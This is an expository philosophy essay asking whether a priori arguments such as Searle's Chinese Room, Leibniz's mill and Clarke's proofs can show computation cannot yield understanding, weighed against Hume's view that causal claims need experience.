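# Whether a priori arguments can show that computation cannot yield understanding

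## What the question asks and what would answer it

Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether a computer could understand anything just by running a program. Some hold that the right program would be enough, on any machine able to run it. Others hold that no program could be enough, because programs are rules for rearranging symbols, and a machine can follow such rules without regard to what the symbols mean. This second group mostly doesn't run experiments but reasons from the nature of computation to a conclusion about every computer that anyone could build. The question is whether reasoning alone can support a conclusion that broad, or whether somebody has to build the machines and study the brains to find out.

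Two papers show the difference between a claim that experience can test and one argued for in advance. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked about "imaginable computers" rather than the few then in working order. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes, which anyone could check by waiting. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never by itself sufficient for having states that are about anything. If his argument works, it settles the matter without waiting for future machines. But the eighteenth-century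 Scottish philosopher David Hume held that only experience teaches what causes what. If running a program and understanding are related as cause and effect, Hume's principle implies that Searle could not know the answer in advance. Much of the dispute is about whether they are related in that way.

### Programs and the machines that run them

Computation is the transformation of symbols or states by rules that respond only to their form. A machine that adds small numbers shows what this comes to in practice, and a reader with a pencil can take the machine's place. It is a Turing machine, the idealised computing device that Turing described in 1936. In *Addition on Turing Machines* (2013) the machine reads a tape one square at a time, and numbers appear on the tape as tallies, so that 2 + 3 is `//+///`. At each moment the machine is in one of four working states, A to D, and the state together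 with the mark in the current square selects a rule. Seven rules do the whole job (strokes stand in for the original's asterisks):

| State | Mark in the square | Write | Step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | stroke | right | A |
| A | plus | stroke | right | B |
| B | stroke | stroke | right | B |
| B | blank | blank | left | C |
| C | stroke | blank | left | D |
| D | stroke | stroke | left | D |
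| D | blank | blank | right | stop |

The run starts in state A, with the pencil on the leftmost stroke. The first rule applies twice and moves the pencil past the first number. At the plus, the pencil writes a stroke over it and moves one square right, and the state changes to B. The tape now holds six strokes, one too many. In B, the pencil moves right until it reaches a blank square, then moves back one square, and the state changes to C, which erases the last stroke. In D, the pencil moves back to the left-hand end and stops at the first of the five remaining strokes. The run has fifteen configurations, including the starting one.

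A child who had never heard of addition could do all this. The plus sign only separates the two tallies, and any other mark would work if the second rule mentioned it instead. The syntax of symbols consists of the formal properties by which rules can sort and combine them, while their semantics is what they mean or refer to. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, find both in ordinary arithmetic, where the rules operate on decimal numerals and the numerals name numbers. Which numbers the strokes on the tape name depends on a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* uses *n* + 1 marks for the number *n*, so that zero has a mark of its own. Under that convention, the tape above began with 1 and 2 and ended with 4, so the same seven rules, working on the same strokes, compute the sum plus one.

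A finite table of rules like this is a program, and Turing called the work of constructing such tables "programming". A program is abstract, so the same program can be printed on different pages, but it computes nothing until someone or something runs it. Implementation is the relation between the abstract program and the physical system that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates abstract computation, which mathematicians prove theorems about, from concrete computation in systems such as computers and brains.

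The same abstract computation could run on very different substrates, such as silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Turing's example was the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards, so Turing concluded that electricity cannot matter in theory. He also drew on the mathematical result that one digital computer with enough storage can mimic any other, given the right table of instructions. This is why philosophers feel entitled to argue about a clerk with a rule book and draw conclusions about every computer. But mimicry guarantees only the same outputs for the same inputs, and two methods can agree on every output and still be different methods, as Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025)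 point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*.

Computationalism is the view that having a mind, or understanding, consists in running the right computation. Its defenders mean this literally, but they need not think that anyone could reprogram a mind like a desktop computer. Not all of them model the mind as a Turing machine. Some prefer networks of simple neuron-like units, and many of these theorists doubt that such networks manipulate structured symbols at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them still accept that computation is insensitive to meaning, so replacing Turing machines with networks doesn't by itself answer the worry that computation cannot yield understanding.

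Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, distinguishes two easily confused questions, whether a machine can think and whether a machine could think just by virtue of implementing a program. He answers yes to the first, because he counts brains as machines. He disagrees with computationalists about the second.

### What "understanding" can mean

Understanding is grasping what something means or why it is so. People use the word for at least three achievements, and an argument that computers cannot understand may concern any of them.

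In the plainest sense, to understand a word, a rule or a theory is to be able to use it correctly, including in new cases, and to explain it when asked. Someone who understands long division can do an unfamiliar sum and show a child where she made a mistake. Turing's test tests abilities like these.

Understanding can also mean having states that are about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a technical term that has little to do with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the examples of a desire for chocolate, which is about chocolate, and a thought about Harry Potter, which is about Harry Potter even though he doesn't exist. Because a belief is about something, it can be right or wrong. The belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is true if he is French and false if he isn't. The strokes on the adding machine's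 tape are about numbers only because readers interpret them that way. Searle and his opponents disagree over whether anything in a computer could be about something in the way a belief is, regardless of how its users interpret it.

Understanding can also mean conscious grasp, the experience of following a remark rather than merely hearing it. Anyone who has struggled with a station announcement in a half-learned language, and then suddenly understood it, has felt the difference. Some philosophers tie all understanding to consciousness, but others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a program might create understanding without consciousness, and how a sophisticated robot might have a dog's level of consciousness without any grasp of language.

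An argument can rule out one of these kinds of understanding without ruling out the others, as an example from Turing shows. In 1948 he described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out written instructions by hand. The operator need not know chess, or even that a game is going on. She can copy "N-KB3" onto a slip and push it under a door without knowing what it means. Suppose someone argues that each step requires only matching and copying marks, that this takes no awareness of chess, and that an operator who has never heard of the game therefore produces its moves with no conscious grasp of them. This is a good argument, but it does not settle whether anything in the room has the ability to play. The people outside see legal and perhaps strong moves, and the argument does not help them decide whether to credit the operator, the operator together with her instructions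 and paper, or nobody. Whatever plays could not explain its moves, so it would have at most half the ability. The argument also does not establish whether the marks in her working notes, which keep track of bishops and squares, are about bishops and squares. Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, has a similar structure and raises the same question of which kind of understanding is missing.

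### What one can know without looking

A claim is a priori if a person can know it by reasoning from concepts or definitions, without observation. For example, a person can know that a carton of a dozen eggs contains two half-dozens without opening it. A claim is empirical if only observation or experiment can establish it, such as the claim that one of the eggs has gone bad.

A causal claim says that one thing does or does not bring about another, distinct thing, while a constitutive claim says what something consists in. Suppose a brick is holding a door open. The claim that its weight stops the door from swinging shut is causal, and on a windy day a light brick might not be enough. The claim that stopping the door makes the brick a doorstop is constitutive, because nothing further has to happen for the brick to become one. Functionalists think of minds in much this way. They define mental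 states by the causal roles they play, so what matters is whether something plays the role, not what it is made of.

"Running this program is sufficient for understanding Chinese" can be read as a causal or a constitutive claim. On the causal reading, running the program produces the understanding, as striking a match produces a flame. On the constitutive reading, which is the computationalist's, the understanding consists in running the program. If Hume was right, reasoning alone can't refute the causal reading. It has a better chance of refuting the constitutive one, because people can often tell from definitions that one thing doesn't consist in another. But definitions don't always settle what something consists in. Chemists found out by experiment that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and they couldn't have learned this by thinking about the word "water".

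In his 1980 paper, Searle takes it to be an empirical fact about causes that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. He tries to show by argument that no program is sufficient by itself, using the case of a person who carries out the program and still lacks the relevant intentional states. By 1990 he was asking whether the program is "constitutive of thinking", which at least makes clear which reading of the question he meant.

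### How strong is the "cannot"?

"Computers cannot understand" can also be read as a stronger or weaker claim. The strongest version is that no digital computer could ever understand, whatever program it runs and whatever cameras, limbs or upbringing people give it. A weaker version is that computation alone does not suffice. Understanding would then also require something else, perhaps a body or a history of dealings with the world, which a computer might have. The weakest version is that present designs do not suffice, which leaves open the possibility that a later design could succeed by computation alone.

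A single computer that understood would refute the strongest claim, that no computer could understand. No number of failed machines could prove that claim, because there would always be other imaginable computers that nobody had tried, so its defenders need an argument. The more modest claim, that running a program is not enough for understanding, would survive the discovery of a computer that understood, because its understanding might depend partly on its body or history. To count against the modest claim, someone would have to show that the program alone produced the understanding, for instance by changing everything else and finding the understanding intact. Claims about present designs have to be tested, and they go out of date as designs change.

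Writers shift between stronger and weaker versions of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces Searle's argument as an attempt to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future", which is close to the strongest claim. It later quotes Searle's own conclusion, which is only the modest claim that no digital computer understands Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning on the basis of the program it implements.

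Campero and colleagues offer a good model for keeping these claims apart. They sort fourteen objections to the possibility of consciousness in digital AI into three degrees. Degree 1 covers objections that consciousness depends on something other than computational structure, or on something in addition to it, but that do not directly rule out a conscious digital system. Degree 2 covers objections that the right structure would be very hard to realise digitally, and degree 3 covers objections that this would be impossible. They assign only six of the fourteen to degree 3, with three in degree 2 and five in degree 1. Because their subject is consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, their verdicts do not carry over to understanding, but their scheme does. Degree 3 corresponds to "no computation could ever suffice" and degree 1 to "computation alone does not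 suffice". Degree 2 is a looser match for "present designs do not suffice", because it includes obstacles that might outlast current designs.

The scheme's second dimension comes from the vision scientist David Marr. An objection may concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the method it uses to get from one to the other, or the physical material that carries out the method. The adding machine can be described at each of these levels. It turns 2 and 3 into 5, it does so by filling the gap and erasing the last stroke, and it may do so in pencil or in brass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another table that adds by erasing marks from the left-hand end instead, which is a different method for the same task.

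Some well-known arguments have no fixed place in the scheme. Campero and colleagues leave the Chinese Room unclassified because Searle could be targeting either the symbol-manipulating programs of classical AI or all computation. They say much the same of arguments that current algorithms lack something crucial for understanding, including one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. If every computational approach will share the limits of current algorithms, such an argument has degree 2. If it instead points towards a better computational approach, it is not an objection to digital minds. Inferring the limits of all later systems from those of today's is an induction from experience, so an argument that relies on this inference is not a priori.

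Arguments for impossibility also differ in method. Some philosophers imagine examining matter or a machine and report finding no thinking there. Others imagine a person carrying out the program, deduce the conclusion from definitions of "program" and "mind", or ask what makes a physical system count as computing. Still others use mathematical proofs about what formal systems cannot do, or claims about what a system could learn from text alone.

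## Clarke and Leibniz on why mechanism cannot think, and Hume's reply

Before computers existed, philosophers tried to work out what matter can do by imagining it. They pictured bodies dividing, colliding and changing shape, found nothing that looked like a thought, and concluded that matter in motion could not think. They used "thought" to cover pains and passions as well as reasoning, so a successful proof would have ruled out conscious understanding along with the rest of the mind.

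### What Locke and Clarke found in matter

The English philosopher John Locke used this method in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), as part of a proof that God exists. He argued that something must have existed from eternity, and that it could not have been unthinking matter. A pebble that had always existed at rest would stay "a dead inactive lump", because it could not set itself moving. Even if motion had always existed too, in his view the smallest pieces of matter, whatever their shape, would act on each other just as bodies a foot across do. They could only "knock, impel, and resist one another". He adds that unthinking particles gain nothing from being put together except a new position.

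Locke is denying here only that matter could be the original source of thought, although the passage, read alone, looks like a proof that no arrangement of matter could think. Earlier in the same book he says that he sees no contradiction in God's giving some degree of thought to "certain systems of created senseless matter". This is compatible with the proof, because such matter would have received its thought from God.

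Locke bases this concession on the effects we already attribute to motion. As far as we can conceive, motion produces only more motion, yet we allow that motions in bodies produce pain or the sight of a colour. Locke says that here we have to "quit our reason" and attribute the effect to God's will. If God has given motion effects that we can't conceive it having, then our failure to conceive of thinking matter doesn't show that there is none. Locke wasn't recommending materialism. He said he was speaking of knowledge rather than probability, and he complained about people who find one view inconceivable and "throw themselves violently into the contrary hypothesis", which is no easier to conceive.

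Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), a clergyman and a leading defender of Newton's physics, wanted the certainty that Locke thought unavailable. In his 1704 Boyle Lectures, part of a series founded to prove the Christian religion against unbelievers, he promised to reason as mathematically as the subject allowed. In the central passage, quoted in Russell (1995), *Hume's Treatise and the Clarke-Collins Controversy*, Clarke argues that however anyone changes, combines or divides figures (shapes), the results "are still nothing but Figure", and that motions likewise add up only to motion. He held that thinking is a distinct quality and that nothing can give another thing a perfection it lacks itself. He concluded that figure and motion can't give rise to thinking, which must belong to an immaterial substance.

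Clarke allowed that a cause might have the perfection "in higher degree" rather than actually. An editor's note to Clarke's *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God* explains that scholastic philosophers invented this clause to deal with a difficulty about God, who causes things to be cheerful, tidy or well-dressed without straightforwardly being any of these himself. On this view, a mind could make matter, because mind is the higher thing, but matter could never make a mind. Clarke relied on this asymmetry to prove that the world began with an intelligent being.

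Clarke's phrase "arise from, or be compounded of" also joins two claims that need different support. The claim that thinking is compounded of motions is constitutive, and it's fairly plausible that combining motions only produces more motion. But this doesn't rule out the causal claim that thinking arises from motions, since a cause need not be an ingredient of its effect. Clarke relies on his principle about perfections to get from rejecting the first claim to rejecting the second.

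### The unity of consciousness, and Collins's circle

Clarke published another argument in a 1706 letter to the theologian Henry Dodwell, who had claimed that the soul is naturally mortal and that baptism makes it immortal. Attfield (1977) reconstructs the argument in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*. Its main premise is that the qualities of a compound are the sum or result of qualities of the same sort in its parts. The weight of a horse and cart, for example, is the combined weight of the horse, the wheels and the bodywork. Every material thing has parts, because God at least could divide it. If a brain were conscious, its consciousness would therefore have to result from something like consciousness in its particles. But a person isn't made up of many smaller thinkers, and nothing else in the particles resembles consciousness. Clarke concluded that the soul must be "indiscerpible", or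 impossible to tear apart, and so immaterial.

Anthony Collins, a freethinker who had been close to Locke in the last two years of Locke's life, took Dodwell's side against Clarke in an exchange that ran to more than 400 pages. According to *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008), both men accepted that a body consists of actually distinct parts and so lacks the kind of unity that Clarke demanded. But Collins denied that a power of the whole has to be present in the parts. He pointed out that several arcs can form a circle although no arc is circular, and that a musical instrument can produce harmony although none of its parts can do so alone.

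Collins applied the point to brains in a 1707 pamphlet, which Barham and Keck excerpt in *Does Matter Think?*. He argued that each particle of a brain might have some power to contribute to thinking even though none is conscious when separate, just as something sweet may stop tasting sweet when its parts are separated. He also accused Clarke of arguing from ignorance by treating the known powers of matter as its only powers, when Clarke needed to prove that it could have no others. Watts, who borrowed Clarke's reasoning to argue that extension cannot think, summarised it as requiring that each part either think or "do something towards it in the whole". Collins could have accepted that summary, because his view required only that the parts contribute to the whole.

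Clarke replied that a circle and its arcs are the same sort of thing in the only sense he needed, since both are figures. As Attfield puts it, one formula fits both. Every point on a circle of radius *r* around the origin, and so every point on its arcs, satisfies *x*² + *y*² = *r*². Clarke also rejected harmony as a counterexample, because in the hearer's mind it is a sound made up of sounds, and in the instrument it is a motion made up of motions.

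Collins had already agreed that figures come only from figures and motions only from motions. He held that new kinds of each could still arise, so that a round body could have parts that weren't round. He took consciousness to be a kind of motion, and Clarke asked how anyone could believe that. Attfield thinks Collins's case "looks thin indeed" given what he had conceded, but the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, whom Russell quotes, thought Collins had "by far the best of the argument".

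The circle refutes the claim that a whole can have no quality its parts lack. The adding machine would refute it too, since it adds although none of its seven rules does. But in both cases a person can work out what the whole is like from the parts and their arrangement. Anyone who knows the arcs and how they join knows that they make a circle. Nobody can do this for particles and a thought, so the circle isn't an example of what Collins needed. His charge that Clarke argued from ignorance is stronger, because it doesn't require Collins to show how particles could make a thought.

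Collins also turned Clarke's premise against him. Clarke thought that whatever exists must be somewhere, so he was reluctant to deny that souls are extended. If God could divide an extended soul, then by Clarke's reasoning it can't be conscious. If God can make an extended soul that nothing could divide, he could also make indivisible matter. Clarke answered in *A Second Defence of the Immateriality and Natural Immortality of the Soul* that such difficulties were "wide of the main question" unless someone found a fault in his proof about matter. This is a poor answer, because Collins had taken the difficulty from that proof.

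According to *Can Matter Think?*, Clarke's views about causation led him to demand that a compound's real qualities be of the same kind as those of its parts, and the dispute was partly about how much people can know. Hume later attacked Clarke's position on both points.

### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was Clarke's opponent in another long controversy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Samuel Clarke*), but the two largely agreed that a machine cannot think. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine built so that it thinks, feels and perceives. If it were enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, he says, she would find parts pushing one another but nothing that would explain a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a compound or a machine.

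Leibniz enlarges the machine so that a visitor can see everything clearly, which means no one can object, as they could with Locke's particles, that the mechanism is too small for anyone to see how it works. His complaint is also more careful than Clarke's, since he says only that the moving parts don't explain perception. Someone who believes that motions cause perceptions could agree, and add that people often know what causes something before they can explain how.

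It's unclear what the visitor should have expected to see. If she walked around inside a brass version of the adding machine, she would see strokes appear and disappear, but she wouldn't see any adding unless she knew that the strokes were tallies. Leibniz could answer that perceiving doesn't depend on a convention about tallies. Even so, a person can watch every part of a machine move without recognising what it is doing, so the visitor's failure to notice a perception is weak evidence that there isn't one.

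Someone walking through an enlarged brain would also find only moving parts. This wouldn't have troubled Leibniz, because he didn't think that perception belongs to brains either. But anyone who holds, as Searle does, that brains are machines that think can't easily use the mill against computers. If finding only moving parts shows that a machine can't understand, it shows the same about a brain.

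### Whom Hume was answering, and about what

In *Of the immateriality of the soul*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume replies to the argument that matter cannot cause thought. He names no opponent and says only that people commonly make the argument "in the schools". Russell argues that Clarke was a prime target of the *Treatise* as a whole, and that "Clarke and others" had put forward the argument Hume restates here. Part of Russell's evidence is that Hume knew people who were familiar with the dispute. Hume's mentor Lord Kames had written to Clarke in 1723 about difficulties in the Boyle Lectures. While preparing the *Treatise* for publication in London in the late 1730s, Hume also knew Pierre Desmaizeaux, who had been Collins's closest friend.

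Russell also finds that Hume's criticisms in the book count against Clarke's views on the soul, personal identity and free will, while Hume's own views on these subjects broadly agree with Collins's. Hume even compares personal identity to the identity of an oak, a ship and a river, as Collins had done. This makes a good case that Hume had Clarke in view, though not Clarke alone. Hume's wording when he states the argument, "Divide a body as often as you please", is at least as close to Locke's "Divide matter into as many parts as you will" as to anything Russell quotes from Clarke.

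Before he reaches the argument, Hume separates two questions that Clarke had treated as one. One is what substance thoughts belong to, where a substance is a thing supposed to underlie and support qualities. Hume thinks this question has no meaning. He holds that every idea copies some earlier impression, meaning something felt or perceived, and he asks which impression gave anyone an idea of the mind's substance, whether it is pleasant or painful, and whether it is constant or comes and goes. If nobody can say, then "material substance" and "immaterial substance" are equally empty answers. Attfield objects that thoughts have to be somebody's thoughts, since nobody could pick one out without picking out a thinker. He may be right, but Hume's reply about causes doesn't depend on whether thoughts need a thinker.

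The other question is what causes thoughts, and Hume regards it as perfectly intelligible. Before answering it, he discusses where thoughts are. Opponents of materialism argued that a thought can't be joined to a divisible body, because the thought would have to be to the left or right of the body or spread through it, and nobody can conceive of a passion "of a yard in length". Hume agrees that a passion or a smell isn't anywhere. But he points out that the sight of a table does have length and breadth, so by the same argument it couldn't be joined to an indivisible soul. A thing also doesn't need a location to have causes. The taste of a fig always comes with the fig's colour and texture, although the taste isn't round and isn't in the middle of the fruit. In the same way, a motion in the body could cause a thought that isn't located anywhere in the body.

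Clarke's argument from the unity of consciousness concerns what kind of thing can be conscious, so Hume would treat it as part of the empty dispute about substance. Clarke's argument from figure and motion, however, bears on causes.

### "Any thing may produce any thing"

Hume describes the argument he opposes as follows. However we divide a body, it is still body, and however we move it, we get only motion. It seems absurd that motion in a circle should be only motion while motion in an ellipse is also a passion, or that two round particles should produce pain by colliding and two triangular ones pleasure. Since matter can change only in ways like these, and none of these changes gives us any idea of thought, people conclude that matter cannot cause thought. Hume says that few have been able to resist this argument, yet nothing is easier to refute.

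Hume starts from a premise he thinks he proved earlier in the *Treatise*, that nobody ever perceives a connexion between a cause and its effect. Someone who had never seen a magnet could study the grey bar for a year without discovering that it pulls nails. She finds out by bringing a nail close to it, and after a few trials she expects the next nail to move. Even then she sees only the magnet and then the movement. Hume calls this repeated occurrence of one kind of event with another constant conjunction, and he holds that people learn about causes only through it.

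Reason could rule out in advance that two things are constantly conjoined if they were contrary, so that the existence of one excluded the existence of the other. Hume holds that no two real things are contrary in this way. So, for all anyone can tell by reasoning alone, any kind of thing might regularly accompany any other. This is what he means by saying that, considered a priori, "any thing may produce any thing". He is describing what reason cannot rule out, which doesn't imply that every such pairing occurs.

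Hume adds that it makes no difference how closely a cause resembles its effect, which rejects Clarke's principle that a cause must already have what it gives. His conclusion also means that materialists cannot prove by reflection that matter does cause thought. Philosophers have since disputed how far Hume's premise holds, but it is easy to see why he applied it to matter and thought.

Hume's example is a lever with a one-pound weight at each end. If both weights are the same distance from the centre, they balance. If one is two feet from the centre and the other is one foot, their turning effects are two foot-pounds and one foot-pound, and the farther weight goes down. Hume says nobody could find in the two bodies any "principle of motion dependent on their distances from the center". The calculation is consistent with his claim, because it applies a law about levers, and he is asking how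 anyone could have found that law in the weights.

Someone might argue that a position of bodies can never cause thought because, whichever way you turn it, it is nothing but a position of bodies. The same reasoning would imply that it can never cause motion. But we can see that moving a weight along a lever causes motion, so the reasoning must be bad. The lever example refutes only this argument, and is not evidence that positions of bodies cause thought.

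Locke would have resisted the comparison. He thought that when one body strikes another and sets it moving, the cause and the effect "seem to have SOME CONNEXION", whereas nobody can conceive how particles produce a taste or a sound. If we do sometimes see how causes produce their effects, as Locke thought, then failing to see how matter could produce thought might tell us something about whether it can. Hume held that we never see how causes produce their effects, and that people find collisions more intelligible than sensations only because they have seen so many and are used to how they turn out. Hume's reply to the argument from inspection depends on this point more than on any other.

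Having rejected the proof of impossibility, Hume turns to experience. He says that we certainly observe a constant conjunction of motion and thought, because everyone can perceive that changes in his body change his thoughts and feelings. The effects of fever and wine are examples. To the objection that this depends on the union of soul and body, he answers that it returns to the question about substance. We find by experience that thought and motion, though different, are constantly united. In Hume's view, we know no more than this about causes and effects among bodies, so we may conclude that motion "may be, and actually is" the cause of thought.

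The evidence for this last step is thin. Wine changes a person's thoughts, which shows that the body affects thinking, but not that it produces thinking unaided. A dirty window, similarly, changes the light in a room without being its source. Hume's rules for judging causes, given elsewhere in the *Treatise*, require more than one familiar observation. To answer Clarke, however, Hume didn't need to show that the body is sufficient for thought. Clarke had claimed to know that matter could not cause thought, and the lever example is enough to undermine that claim without the evidence from wine.

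### Hume's dilemma, and why the materialists gain

Clarke didn't believe that matter moves itself, and Attfield reports that he explained gravity by God's continual activity. He could therefore have accepted Hume's comparison with the lever and said that the weights don't cause the motion either, because God does. Hume's closing dilemma addresses this reply: either nothing counts as a cause unless the mind can perceive, in its ideas of the two things, how they are connected, or things count as cause and effect whenever we find them constantly conjoined.

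Hume argues that if we accept something as a cause only when we perceive its connexion with its effect, we must conclude that nothing is a cause, not even God. Our idea of God, like every other idea, comes from particular impressions, and none of them contains any power. Saying that the will of an infinitely powerful being must be connected with its effects gives no insight into what the connexion is. Hume thinks that we can define power only as connexion, so the claim amounts to the tautology that a being whose will is connected with every effect is connected with every effect.

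Hume argues that if we bring in God to supply the power that matter seems to lack, we must make God the cause of people's decisions too, "bad as well as good", since nobody perceives a connexion between a person's mind and her decisions either. He mentions the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche and other followers of Descartes, who ascribed the mind's actions to God but tried to make an exception for the will. Clarke had even more reason to avoid this result because, as Russell explains, he held that only immaterial substances have the power to begin an action, and that without free will people could not be accountable to God.

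Hume treats these as the only two options, but causes might also have real connexions with their effects that nobody can perceive. Locke suggests roughly this when he says that God has attached sensations to motions. This third option avoids the dilemma but doesn't help Clarke, because if there are connexions that nobody can perceive, failing to perceive one between matter and thought is no evidence that it isn't there.

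Hume concludes that constant conjunction makes things causes and effects, and that this "evidently gives the advantage to the materialists". Their opponents had relied on a proof that matter could not cause thought. Without that proof, whether matter causes thought becomes a question for observation, and Hume thinks that observation already supports the materialist answer. He doesn't mean that the soul is made of matter, since he has just called that question unintelligible, and earlier in the section he criticizes materialists for giving every thought a place in space. He concludes only that matter and motion may "often" be regarded as causes of thought, "as far as we have any notion of that relation".

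## Which impossibility claims Hume's reply can reach

Hume's reply to Clarke is about causes, and Hume took a cause and its effect to be two separate things. He even thought it essential that the cause comes first, as Millican shows in *What Hume Really Thought about Causation* (2019). So his claim that any thing may produce any thing is about pairs of things, not about what a single thing consists in.

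Suppose a company sells a tablet and promises that it will make a child taller than her brother. To find out whether it works, we have to give it to children and measure them, not just think about tablets and heights. But we can know without a trial that being taller than him doesn't consist in swallowing the tablet, because being taller is a relation between two heights, and a child of any height can swallow a tablet. Concluding from this that the tablet couldn't work would repeat Clarke's mistake.

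"Computation could never bring about understanding" is a causal claim, and Hume thought that only experience could support such claims. "Running a program is not what understanding consists in" is a claim about what understanding is, not about what causes it. Millican explains in *Hume on Modality* that Hume later divided truths into "relations of ideas", such as those of arithmetic, whose falsehood nobody can conceive, and "matters of fact", which could conceivably have been false. Causal truths are all matters of fact, because no conceptual necessity links distinct events. If a philosopher could show that running a program is not what understanding consists in, just as swallowing a tablet is not what being taller consists in, she would have found a relation of ideas, and Hume's principle would give nobody a reason to reject it.

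### What Hume himself ruled out

Hume himself rules out a priori that passions, tastes and smells have a place. He argues that anything with a place is either extended or a mathematical point. If a desire were extended, it would have a shape, but no shape suits a desire. If it were a point, several desires side by side could form something with length, breadth and thickness, which he calls "evidently absurd". He concludes that a desire exists without being anywhere, and that most things "do and must exist after this manner".

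He argues in the same way about the fig. Its taste can't be in only one part, since every part tastes the same, and it can't be spread through the whole, since it would then have the fig's shape. He thinks people still place the taste in the fruit because the two are already related by causation and by appearing at the same time, and people tend to add a further relation to complete the union. He rules out the shared location a priori but doesn't deny the causal connection.

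Someone who thinks desires are brain states will say that a desire has a place, but that people can't tell this just by having one. Hume could ignore this possibility because he treated a desire as a perception, with nothing to it beyond what appears. Understanding isn't obviously like that, since a person can be wrong about whether she understands something. Hume also warns, in his discussion of Spinoza, that conclusions about how impressions must or can't be connected may not hold for objects, because an object may differ from the impression in the respect the reasoning relies on. The same risk arises when someone reasons from what it's like to follow a remark to a conclusion about what understanding could never consist in.

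### Conceiving and knowing

Hume's confidence that reason can't rule out causes depends on the inference that whatever people can conceive is possible. Millican counts about thirty places where Hume states or uses this inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* illustrates it with a horror film in which a beheaded body keeps moving. Viewers can follow the story, so they can't know from concepts alone that beheading stops a body from moving.

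People seem able to conceive of impossible things, which is a problem for Hume's reply. Before anyone had proved that no fraction has a square of exactly 2, a mathematician could imagine finding one. Perhaps a person can likewise imagine motion producing thought even though it never could. Hume can answer that the mathematician didn't conceive of the fraction clearly, but then it's hard to know when anyone has conceived of anything clearly enough.

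This objection barely weakens Hume's reply to Clarke. If conceiving of something doesn't guarantee that it's possible, we can't know that matter could think just by imagining it, but Clarke still hasn't proved that it couldn't. However, Hume can no longer say that people will "never discover a reason" why one thing can't cause another, because somebody did discover one in the case of the fraction. So people who accept Hume's principle still have to read the next proposed proof, though they have good reason to be suspicious of it.

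The argument from inspection needs a different and weaker inference, from what people can't conceive to what is impossible. Millican notes that Hume never makes this inference and seems to accept that humans can't conceive some possible facts. On Hume's account, a person who has never eaten a pineapple can't form an idea of its taste, even though pineapples have one.

### Necessary truths that chemists discovered

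In lectures in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some truths are necessary although people can learn them only by experience. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, but Kripke held that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine states the general claim using "rigid designators", terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. If two such terms refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible situation. A person who thinks she is imagining a lake of water without H2O is imagining a lake of some other liquid that looks like water.

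Kripke's example is another case of something conceivable that turns out to be impossible, which makes Hume's inference from conceivability to possibility look even weaker. The example does not undermine his claim about knowledge, and even illustrates it, since water is necessarily H2O but nobody could have discovered this without experiments.

Kripke's point is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants to refute computationalism a priori. Someone in 1700 could have correctly said that her concept of water didn't include oxygen or hydrogen, but she would have been wrong to infer that water doesn't consist of them. A philosopher today may be just as correct that the concept of running a program doesn't include understanding, but that alone doesn't show that understanding consists in something else.

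Kripke himself made an exception for pain. As Levine summarises the argument, we can conceive that a statement identifying a mental state with a physical one is false, and since true identities hold in every possible situation, the statement is false. Kripke didn't think anyone could explain away this conceivability as they can with water. A liquid can look like water without being water, but whatever feels like pain is pain. Even if he was right about pain, it's doubtful that the same holds for understanding, because people often feel they understand something when they don't. Students may think they have followed a lecture and then find they can't do the exercises. His exception might cover conscious grasp, but it gives no reason to treat the ability to use and explain words, or the aboutness of beliefs, any differently from water.

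Levine thinks that even the argument about experience proves less than Kripke wanted. He keeps the intuition but uses it to support a conclusion about what people can know, not about what exists. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers describes several well-known arguments for dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical, as starting from a gap in knowledge between physical truths and truths about consciousness and inferring a gap in reality. He grants that critics often resist this inference. Anyone who argues that computation can't be understanding because nobody can see how it could be would have to make the same inference.

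### If a thing's nature fixes its powers

Realists about causal powers reject Hume's picture of causes altogether. They hold that what a thing can do belongs to its nature. Salt dissolves in water because of what salt is, and a white powder that sat undissolved in the same conditions would not be salt. On this view, "any thing may produce any thing" is false, whatever people can imagine. A follower of Clarke might use this view to argue that if the nature of matter includes only powers to move and be moved, matter can't produce thought.

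But she would have to say how she knows what the nature of matter includes. People learned that salt dissolves by putting it in water. If powers belong to the natures of things, then learning a thing's nature requires learning its powers, and she would need experiments to do that.

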